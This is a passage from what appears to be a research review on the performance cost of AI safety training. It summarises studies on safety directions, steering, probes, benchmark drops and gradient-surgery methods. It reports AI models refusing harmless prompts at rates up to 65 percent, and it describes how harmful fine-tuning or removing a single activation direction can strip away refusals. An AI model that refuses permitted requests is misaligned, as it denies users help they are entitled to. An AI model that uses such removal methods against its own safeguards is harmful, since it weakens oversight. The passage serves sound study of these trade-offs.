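*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for safety directions in five open Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model has a base version and an aligned version, which its developers trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and took the main directions of the difference as candidate safety directions. They also built candidates by training the base models only on safe responses.

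They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-trained models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. About the same share of the weight change lay along the candidate directions in both cases. If those directions mainly carried safety, the harmful training should have moved the weights along them more than the maths training did. Changes along these directions also improved maths and made the model harmful more effectively than changes along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions reflect learning in general.

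In another experiment, harmful examples made up 20 percent of the maths data. For the smallest Qwen model, training on this mixture raised maths accuracy from 47 to 60 percent and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change to the model that lay along the top half of the candidate directions gave an accuracy of 55 percent and a harmfulness of 1.80. Keeping a random half of the directions gave 53 percent and 1.63. For the largest Qwen model, keeping the top half preserved only one of the seven points of accuracy gained, but almost half of the rise in harmfulness. Neither result suggests that the top directions separate harmful learning from useful learning.

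Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of different changes overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical ones. If one set is a single safety direction and the other contains the capability directions, this measure equals τ. The overlap expected by chance is then the number of capabilities divided by d, as in Young's crowding term. Every pair of changes overlapped more than expected by chance. In the safety-trained models, the strongest overlap was between maths training and safety training.

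The researchers found a similar pattern in the activations, which they recorded for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts. The main directions of the maths and harmful activations overlapped more than they would by chance, and in some cases more than the main directions of the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

These results are a problem for anyone who takes the safety direction from the difference between two versions of a model, because that difference also contains general learning. A safety direction could still exist, since the tests compare directions that account for much of the variation and could miss one that accounts for little. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues in which removing a single direction from a model's activations stopped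 it from refusing. Young's theory also allows safety and capability to overlap, and more overlap only means a higher τ.

### Safety and correctness in computer code

Yan and Yao (2026) measured the angles between safety directions and a performance direction in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write Python programs and used an automatic checker to find five types of security vulnerability. For each type, the safety direction was the average activation for safe programs minus the average for vulnerable ones. The performance direction, which represented correctness, came from about 400 pairs of programs. Both programs in each pair were safe but only one worked, so that differences in safety wouldn't affect the direction.

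The researchers calculated the cosines at the attention heads whose removal most changed the model's preference for safe code. Attention heads are small components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers also steered the model by adding only the safety direction at such heads, and measured how many programs still did what the user asked. The table shows both results.

| Vulnerability | Cosine of safety and correctness | Change in correct programs when steering for safety alone |
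|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | −0.20 | −18.6 points |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a user's browser) | −0.12 | −11.8 points |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data that can run hidden code) | −0.04 | −3.9 points |
| Poor checking of security certificates | 0.14 | +19.6 points |
| Code injection (running a user's input as code) | 0.15 | −15.7 points |

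The sign of the cosine matches the sign of the change in correctness in four of the five cases. The exception is code injection, where the cosine is positive but the share of correct programs fell from 25.5 to 9.8 percent. The comparison is rough, because each type had only 51 to 70 test questions and the researchers used those same questions to choose the best steering strength for each type. For certificates, steering also failed to make the code safer, and the share of vulnerable programs rose from 5.9 to 7.8 percent.

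The tax rates would have been little help in predicting these losses. A cosine of −0.20 means a rate of 0.04, so the safety gain available without losing correctness is 98 percent of B. The low rate suggests that a method could protect correctness while giving up little safety, but steering for safety alone does nothing to protect it. Developers need the signed cosine to predict the effect of such steering.

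They would also need a separate cosine for each kind of safety. The five cosines average −0.01, so someone looking only at the average might conclude that secure code and correct code are unrelated. Yan and Yao found mean cosines between −0.16 and 0.08 across all 1,024 heads, so the choice of heads matters too.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and other traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured directions for seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trait, they wrote five instructions to show it and five to show the opposite. They paired every instruction with 30 questions and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of instructions as the trait's direction.

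Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) formed one group, with an average cosine between traits of 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. Sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence formed another. Traits from different groups had average cosines between −0.20 and −0.45. Random directions in these models would typically have cosines of less than 0.02 in magnitude.

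If helpfulness stands for performance and harmlessness for safety, these results suggest that the two objectives partly agree. At a cosine of 0.37, the average for the first group in Llama, weighting them equally would preserve 83 percent of the performance gain, compared with 71 percent if they were unrelated. The group also shows why per-task rates can't simply be added. If every pair in it had a cosine of exactly 0.37, the rates of harmlessness with the other three traits would sum to 0.41, but the joint rate would be 0.24.

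However, a direction that comes from telling a model to be helpful isn't necessarily the direction that makes its answers more accurate. One instruction for harmlessness told the model that it was a safe and responsible AI, and one for the opposite said it had no safety constraints. The traits may overlap because such instructions all describe a good or a bad assistant. Applying Young's formula would require directions for diagnosis or dosing, which these instructions don't provide.

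Nghiem and colleagues also tracked the seven directions while fine-tuning the models on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary maths problems. A single combination of the traits accounted for 79 percent of the variation in how the activations moved. Harmlessness and helpfulness fell together along this combination, while power-seeking rose. In the Llama and Gemma models, the maths problems moved the activations in nearly the same direction as the bad medical advice, but not as far.

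The distance moved along this axis was not enough to predict behaviour. Two Llama training runs moved about equally far along it, but one model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of the test questions and the other to 29 percent. When the researchers used all seven traits, they missed only 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) on datasets they had not used to develop the method.

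This gives some support to the idea that directions carry information about what training does. But Nghiem and colleagues had to learn the relationship between directions and behaviour from earlier training runs, and the traits that mattered most differed from model to model. They also needed the fine-tuned model's activations to apply that relationship, so their method detects a change that has already begun, whereas Young wants to predict the change from the starting model alone.

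### How much effect a given cosine has

Predicting an effect also requires a rule for converting cosines into effects. In Young's linear theory, the effect is proportional to the cosine, so a cosine of 0.3 should give 30 percent of the full effect.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) started with a steering vector that made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes. They made 960 other vectors. Some were random, some were random combinations of the eight main directions in the activations, and the rest came from the original data with the sign of each example flipped at random. They scaled every vector to produce a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts, so that all of them changed the model's outputs on those prompts by about the same amount.

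The table groups vectors by their cosine with the original vector and gives each group's average effect as a percentage of the original vector's effect. The last column shows what the effect would be if it were proportional to the cosine.

| Cosine with the original vector | Measured effect | Proportional effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% | −88% |
| −0.49 | −17% | −49% |
| −0.12 | 26% | −12% |
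| 0 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 73% | 30% |
| 0.49 | 85% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 90% |

The effect increased with the cosine throughout but was far from proportional to it. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 had 73 percent of the full effect, and one at right angles still had 29 percent. This may be partly because the original vector isn't the direction that raises the score fastest. In Luo and colleagues' formula for small steps, the effect depends on the angle with the score's gradient, after correcting for how much KL divergence each direction causes. A vector at right angles to the original one could still lie close to that gradient.

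This can't explain the result for the completely random vectors, which on average had 26.5 percent of the full effect. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so linear effects would average out to about zero. Some of the effect must therefore be nonlinear, even at this fairly small KL divergence.

If capabilities respond in the same way, developers could often use cosines to rank the expected changes, but not to calculate their size. Even the ranking would be unreliable for small cosines. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 for the vectors with flipped signs, but only 0.16 for the completely random ones, whose cosines were nearly all between −0.024 and 0.024. Luo and colleagues analysed the cosines only after their main experiment, and the results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model. The effects they measured were on the behaviour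 the vector was meant to change, so the results provide no direct evidence about losses in other capabilities.

The vector's label could also be misleading. In a further test, the researchers steered two models, each with its own vector, on questions where the user was either right or wrong, and scored each model in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. It also lowered three of them when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector simply made the model disagree more. Developers who measured the angle between this vector and a capability might therefore be measuring how much of that capability a model loses by being contrary rather than by being honest.

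### Why almost all cosines are small in a large space

Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,096 activations and 0.00001 for 8 billion weights. A cosine that looks negligible can therefore be far above chance, and researchers need to account for the number of dimensions when they compare cosines from spaces of different sizes.

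Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, met this problem when they studied why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. They compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction that leads from a model's aligned weights back to its pretrained weights. Over all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006, even where the researchers found significant correlations. This is hundreds of times the chance level for random directions. (Real gradients are concentrated in some of the weights, so the true chance level is probably higher.)

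A small cosine can also come from noise. Suppose two gradients share the same signal, but it makes up only 1 percent of each gradient's squared length and the rest is unrelated noise. Their cosine is then 0.01. Averaging each gradient over 10,000 examples cancels most of the noise and raises the cosine to 0.99. Training adds up the effects of many examples, so two objectives can conflict strongly even when their gradients on single examples seem unrelated.

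To get larger numbers, Bach and colleagues calculated the cosine over only the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most in a given part of the network. In one part of the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, this raised the average cosine for examples with large gradients from 0.029 to 0.119. The chance level for 1,000 weights is also higher, at 0.03, so the larger cosine isn't stronger evidence in itself. The correlation between an example's cosine and the size of its gradient was 0.41 with this method and 0.50 without it.

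The result also depended on the choice of weights. The same part of the last layer in Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of −0.03, and the middle layers of both models gave values close to zero. Young's proposal avoids most of this problem because it uses activations, which have thousands of dimensions instead of billions. But it still needs accurate average directions and a comparison with chance, especially for capabilities whose true cosine with safety is small.

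### Detecting a property and changing it

Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property. A direction that detects the property well may have little effect when they add it to the activations, because it can correlate with the property without causing it.

Galeone and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about real and invented places, for example the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a probe could perfectly separate the real from the invented, yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things instead of refusing.

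The researchers built one detection direction from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and a control direction from the output weights for words that begin a refusal. The cosine between them was 0.12 (an angle of 83 degrees). A second detection direction, built from the difference in activations between real and invented things, had a cosine of −0.06 with the control direction. Adding this second direction made the model refuse less often, even though it separated real from invented things almost perfectly. The two detection directions had a cosine of 0.11 with each other, so there was no single direction for detecting invented things.

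Turning the first detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction produced a useful steering vector. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for things with obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for more plausible inventions. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things. The unrotated direction also reduced made-up answers, from about 70 to 40 percent on an earlier set, so the gap between detection and control is partial. The samples are too small to identify the best angle.

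Galeone and colleagues also found that one can't tell from the cosine how easily a behaviour can be steered. They could use a single vector both to detect and to switch the format of the model's output. But a separate detection direction that they built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that vector, much as in the case of invented things. Across four models, the cosine between the detection and control directions stayed between 0.12 and 0.20, while the models' behaviour ranged from mostly making up answers to always refusing.

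Yan and Yao found a similar gap in their study of computer code. They ranked attention heads by how well a probe could tell safe code from vulnerable code using each head's output, and compared this with how much removing the head changed the model's preference for safe code. Among the 256 heads that ranked highest for detection, the two measures were almost uncorrelated. For every type of vulnerability, the most influential head ranked 64th or lower for detection.

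This matters for Young's theory because it defines the two kinds of direction differently. A capability direction is a gradient, so moving along it changes the capability. The safety direction is a detection direction because it measures safety-relevant content, but the formulas treat movement along it as a gain in safety. Young also suggests finding both kinds of direction with probes, so the angle between them could reflect what the model detects rather than what safety training will change.

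Developers could avoid this mismatch by using gradients for both. They would need a smooth safety score, such as the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests, and could then calculate which change in activations raises it fastest. This takes far less computation than a full training run. The resulting angles would still apply only to small steps from the starting model, and the nonlinear effects in Qwen3-14B suggest that the steps may have to be very small.

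## Performance losses measured after safety training

Researchers can measure the loss by testing a model before and after its safety training, without knowing the angle between the objectives. The comparison measures an absolute drop in performance rather than a forgone gain. In published experiments, the drop ranges from nothing measurable to about half of a model's average score, and the largest drops haven't always come with the largest gains in safety.

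### The first models trained on human feedback

An early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired contractors to write sample responses and rank the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 on the samples and used the rankings for RLHF. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarisation, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21 percent of responses, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response, but had no such advantage when it didn't.

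The reinforcement learning also made the models worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), choosing plausible endings for short texts (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. These drops don't show the effect of safety alone, because the contractors' rankings also rewarded helpfulness.

To reduce the drops, the researchers added a second gradient to each update that raises the likelihood of GPT-3's original training text. In effect, they put a performance term back into the weighted sum. This made the drops smaller on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while the contractors' preferences changed little. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

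A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the extra gradient. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. A possible reason is that a stronger penalty shortens the training step without changing its direction, which reduces the model's gains as well as its losses, while the extra gradient turns the step away from changes that damage performance.

InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions, a weakness that these benchmarks don't measure. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

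In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that the loss depended on a model's size. Small models got worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they had to answer without examples, and as well as before when the prompt contained a few. The large models may have learned to recognise what kind of answer a question needs, which the examples would have shown them anyway. RLHF also made models already fine-tuned on code better at programming.

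The paper describes this as "essentially no cost to performance", but it also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. These findings are compatible because ordinary benchmarks contain few requests that a harmless assistant should refuse. The tension appeared both in the trained assistants and in the preference models that scored their responses. Larger preference models were more accurate on both qualities and less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, which suggests that limited capacity caused part of the tension.

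### Safety training after reasoning training

Much larger losses have appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, s1.1-32B, in *Safety Tax*. Its developers had made it by training Qwen-32B-instruct, a general assistant with 32 billion parameters, on worked solutions to difficult problems. Huang and colleagues then added a separate stage of safety training that included no reasoning data.

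The researchers compared two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each, training the model on each for five passes. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed chain of thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from another research group, contains long chains of thought that lead to safe answers. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and other mathematics problems (MATH500), followed by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

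| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

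SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and roughly halved the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, leaving the model worse at these problems than it had been before its reasoning training. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is a difference of three problems, but accuracy also fell on the two larger benchmarks.

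Training on SafeChain lowered the model's accuracy by 0.24 points for each one-point fall in harmful answers. Going from SafeChain's result to DirectRefusal's would lower it by 0.79 points for each further one-point fall. Under the theory, the accuracy lost per point should rise in this way for a model near its performance peak. However, the datasets differ in other ways besides how strongly they push the model towards safety, so the two results may not lie on the same curve.

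DirectRefusal may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Training a control model on harmless questions with equally short chains of thought could show how much of the loss came from this. But short reasoning may not always be harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Zhang and colleagues in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

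Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, testing performance only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in both and cut harmful answers to 6.3 and 1.2 percent. SafeChain's effects varied more. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point of accuracy, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO32B lost 8.1 points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

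LIMO32B lost performance without becoming any safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. The training must have damaged performance in some other way. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because SafeChain's responses came from another DeepSeek model and so resembled the ones it already produced.

The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues dispute this, but they used only a sample of the dataset's harmful questions, so the different results may partly reflect different training data. They limit their claim that the trade-off seems unavoidable to training in separate stages, and they didn't test training on reasoning and safety together.

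Conversely, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers in all three models, with larger increases in the models that gained more on GPQA. The models gained 18, 15 and 9 points on GPQA, and their shares of harmful answers rose by 44, 34 and 13 points respectively. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the pattern is what one would expect if the two objectives were negatively correlated.

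### Smaller losses in later experiments

Later methods have reduced the drop. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making reasoning models safer, including their own method, SAVeR². It trains on safety and reasoning problems together and adjusts the safety gradient when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and safety is the average of eight scores.

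| Training | Capability | Change | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | – | 44.0 |
| SAVeR² | 64.8 | −0.7 | 92.8 |
| TARS | 63.5 | −2.0 | 73.0 |
| PPO | 62.1 | −3.4 | 83.5 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | −3.8 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 61.5 | −4.0 | 82.8 |
| Alpha-Align | 60.0 | −5.6 | 67.8 |

(STAR-1 is a set of safe reasoning examples for the model to imitate. The others use reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO are general algorithms, which the researchers combined with a single reward for safe responses.)

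SAVeR² did better than every other method on both averages, so most of the performance the other methods lost was not necessary for the safety they achieved. Alpha-Align lost the most capability and gained the least safety. On this evidence, knowing only how safe a model has become does not help much in predicting how much performance it has lost.

Sun and colleagues claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the tax, which they define as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, counted as zero if performance rises. By that definition, their models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters show no tax on average capability, because their averages rose by 1.5 and 0.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell only slightly, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, fell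 from 86.6 to 85.3 percent on MMLU, while its share of safe final answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent.

The safety training probably reduced performance by more than these drops show. SAVeR² also includes practice on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, which could have improved the model if the researchers had used it alone. When SAVeR² is compared with the original model, any gain from that practice offsets part of the loss from the safety training.

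Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, report an equally small drop for VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model. Their method, ESPG, makes many randomly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, while also pulling them back towards their starting values. During training, but not testing, the researchers add a system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests.

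With only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, ESPG lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4 to 9.9 percent. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0 to 92.5 percent, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8 percent and accuracy dropped to 91.5 percent. That pull would normally limit the safety gain, so the run without it may have fitted the 30 prompts too closely.

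The researchers also trained the model with GRPO, which lowered accuracy to 88.0 percent and left the unsafe share almost unchanged at 15.2 percent. That run used 1,000 prompts and a different amount of sampling, so it doesn't show that GRPO itself is worse. Each result comes from a single training run. The same AI judge scored the responses in training and in the main test. The researchers had also used the test prompts to check earlier versions of the method.

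On a test of 200 problems, an accuracy of 93 percent has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a measured loss of half a point could easily be zero or several points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the top models well. If a test is too easy for a model, safety training could weaken the model's reasoning without changing its score much. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training s1.1-32B on SafeChain lowered its score by 4 points on MATH500, where it had scored above 90 percent, but by 7 points on GPQA.

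*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. The gains in some of the later experiments don't fit that definition, at least if "sacrifice" means an absolute drop. The survey also notes that in earlier work a slight loss remained even after researchers tried to reduce it, for example by averaging the weights of different models.

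### Refusing harmless requests

Mathematics and programming tests contain few questions that a model could mistake for dangerous ones, so they can't show whether it has started to refuse harmless requests. To a user, an unnecessary refusal can be as useless as a wrong answer. For example, a model might refuse to tell a parent which household medicines could kill a toddler because a poisoner could ask a similar question, even though the parent probably wants to know what to lock away.

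Sun and colleagues measured such refusals with three sets of harmless prompts, some of which look dangerous. The models in the following table all come from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The safety score is the average across two sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts added to training | 22% | 96% |
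| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| SAVeR², without them | 48% | 99% |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |

These are again absolute changes from the original model, and most are much larger than the losses on ordinary benchmarks. STAR-1 lowered average capability by 4 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 30 points. Refusal rates in everyday use are probably lower, because most requests don't resemble harmful ones.

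The claim that SAVeR² eliminates the tax also needs qualifying. Its capability score of 64.8 comes from the version trained without harmless prompts (the safety scores match), and that version refused almost half of the harmless test prompts. Adding harmless prompts to training cut that refusal rate by 25 points and lowered the safety score by only 3, but the model still refused more than four times as many harmless prompts as before safety training.

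SafeChain improved both measures, but the model's safety score was still only 59 percent. RealSafe-R1 and the milder version of SAVeR² reached almost the same safety score as each other, but RealSafe-R1 refused 65 percent of harmless prompts and SAVeR² refused 22 percent. The size of this loss, like the loss of capability, depends heavily on the training method.

Latif and colleagues rewarded their model for helpful answers to harmless prompts but didn't separately test for unnecessary refusals, so the half-point loss they report covers only mathematics. They describe a test for unnecessary refusals as a necessary next step.

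Whether a refusal counts as a loss also depends on who labels the prompts. Huang and colleagues treat a question about a Spanish swear word as harmful, though a language learner could have good reasons to ask it. A refusal improves the safety score if the developers agree with that label, but lowers performance if they label the question harmless.

### The argument for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers argue that safety techniques can make models more capable, which would make the alignment tax negative. Their main example is GPT-4, which is more useful and better behaved than its base model. They also argue that because companies will build more powerful systems anyway, a safety technique is most likely to spread if companies would adopt it for its performance benefits alone.

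Critics agree that one technique can improve both performance and safety, but they object to the comparison with the base model. A base model often ignores instructions, and teaching it to follow them makes it more useful and, by most measures, better aligned. Measuring how much safety training reduces performance would require a version of GPT-4 trained with the same amount of feedback from raters who cared only about helpfulness. The critics expect this version to be at least as capable as the actual GPT-4.

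They make a similar point about agents that think through the consequences of an action before taking it. This planning improves performance, but considering both ethics and effectiveness takes slightly more time than considering effectiveness alone. Others also count the money a company spends on alignment. If the company could have bought a larger improvement by spending that money on something else, they would call the alignment tax positive even though the model got better.

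Much of this dispute comes from using different baselines. Anthropic's large models performed better after safety training, so their absolute drop was negative, but the forgone gain can't be negative under the formulas for a fixed budget.

The derivation behind SAVeR² shows how comparing updates of different lengths can make safety training seem to improve performance. Sun and colleagues compare a joint update, which adds the safety gradient to the reasoning gradient, with an update that uses the reasoning gradient alone. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. For small steps, the reasoning gradient alone raises performance by 1 unit and the joint update raises it by 1.6, so safety seems to add 0.6. But the joint update also moves the model 1.79 times as far. A reasoning-only update of that length would have raised performance by 1.79, so the joint update gains 0.19 less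 over the same distance.

Training doesn't always find the best model within its budget, so joint training could still produce a better-performing model in practice. Safety data might teach the model something useful or keep it from overfitting. A performance-only run with the same budget could test this. In Lu and Jiang's control experiment, which didn't involve safety, the performance-only run performed much better.

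A more theoretical objection is that an agent with one goal will pursue it less effectively if it also has to serve another. Supporters of the negative tax reply that developers could build concern for others into the agent's own goal, which might also support social skills the agent needs. If so, alignment could help the agent with tasks that involve people. But including other people's interests in the goal also changes what counts as good performance, so this reply doesn't show that a safe agent would perform as well by the original measure.

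### Comparing models with each other

The most capable models often also do well in safety tests. Latif and colleagues found that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5 and 4.3 percent of the harmful prompts in the AILuminate benchmark, compared with about 55 percent for two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. Safety training could still reduce a model's performance, because these results compare models that differ in size, training data and how much work their developers put into safety. Measuring the trade-off would require comparing versions of a single model trained with different weights on safety.

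Another of their experiments shows how the two kinds of comparison can give opposite results. Users can switch the chain of thought in Qwen3 models on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes in both modes and measured the share of final answers that were unsafe.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
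| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The larger models, which are generally more capable, gave far fewer unsafe answers than the smaller ones. But at every size, switching on the mode meant to improve problem-solving made the model less safe, though for the largest model the difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only models of different sizes would conclude that capability and safety improve together, and would miss the conflict between them within each model. The experiment involves no safety training, so it doesn't measure performance lost to that training, but people could make the same mistake when comparing models that have had it.

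In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models identified a user's intended task through conversation, and measured how much of the variation between models capability can explain. By "task alignment" they mean working out what a user wants from a vague request, which is different from safety. A user who wants a toy excavator might begin by saying "I need something to keep him busy".

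Differences in capability explained 43 percent of the variance in task alignment for professional work and 50 percent for command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39 percent in both cases. In online shopping, all the models were about equally good at the task once it was clear what the user wanted, yet their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability therefore helps predict this kind of alignment but can't replace measuring it directly.

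If capability is the only predictor, explaining 43 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 in magnitude. That correlation can't serve as ρ in the cost formulas because it describes how finished models differ from one another, while ρ describes how two objectives would change the same model. Two objectives could conflict sharply in every model, and scores on them could still correlate positively across models if some developers have more computing power and better data for both.

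Latif and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, say that gains on safety benchmarks don't necessarily reflect broader improvements in safety. Ulurmak and Kurban consider the relationship between capability and safety scores poorly characterised, partly because organisations test with different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges.

A loss of ability can look like a gain in safety. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8 percent of the harmful prompts in AILuminate, and 18.3 percent of those answers were unsafe. If Latif and colleagues had counted the missing answers as safe, the unsafe share would have been 11.7 percent, although the model had not refused those prompts.

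## Training methods that reduce the loss

Safety training that uses only safety data gives no signal about which changes would harm performance. Developers can correct for this by removing the part of each training step that would harm performance. They can also train only some of the model's weights, average the weights from before and after safety training, or leave the main model unchanged and use a second model to check requests and answers.

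### Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), which computes a separate gradient for each objective. If two gradients have a negative cosine similarity, PCGrad subtracts from each the part that points against the other. Otherwise, it leaves both unchanged. It then adds up the resulting gradients.

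Suppose a model has only two weights. Its performance gradient is p = (5, 0), and its safety gradient is s = (−6, 8), which is twice as long. Their dot product is −30 and their cosine is −0.6. Simply adding them gives (−1, 8), and a step in that direction lowers performance because its dot product with p is −5. PCGrad instead calculates

p′ = p − (p·s / |s|²) s = (5, 0) + 0.3 × (−6, 8) = (3.2, 2.4)

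s′ = s − (p·s / |p|²) p = (−6, 8) + 1.2 × (5, 0) = (0, 8)

p′ is at right angles to s, and s′ is at right angles to p. The sum of p′ and s′ is (3.2, 10.4), and a step in that direction raises both scores. For steps of equal length, the change in performance rises from −12 to 29 percent of its largest possible gain, while the change in safety falls from 87 to 59 percent of its own largest possible gain.

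Developers could have taken the same step with a weighted sum, because (3.2, 10.4) equals 2.2p + 1.3s, which is the direction for λ = 1.3/2.2, or 0.59. For any two conflicting gradients, PCGrad's weights are 1 + c|s|/|p| on performance and 1 + c|p|/|s| on safety, where c is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. PCGrad therefore gives the shorter gradient more weight than the longer one. If the two are equally long, it steps in the same direction as the plain sum, but further.

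Unlike a weighted sum, PCGrad also stops training whenever the two gradients are exactly opposed, because both projections are then zero. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the lowest value of their sum or at a point of exact opposition. In the urgency example, the gradients were opposed at every compromise between the two targets, so PCGrad could stop at one that the developers wouldn't have chosen. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in real gradients to prevent exact opposition. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove in general where training will end.

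In the original experiments, a single network that Yu and colleagues trained with PCGrad on 20 image classification tasks reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 67.7 percent for separate networks. But in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that PCGrad and four other specialised methods had no advantage over well-chosen fixed weights. When they trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, all five methods produced results on the frontier that fixed weights had already traced. In most of the runs they examined, the methods' implied weights barely changed during training.

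### Protecting abilities with sample data

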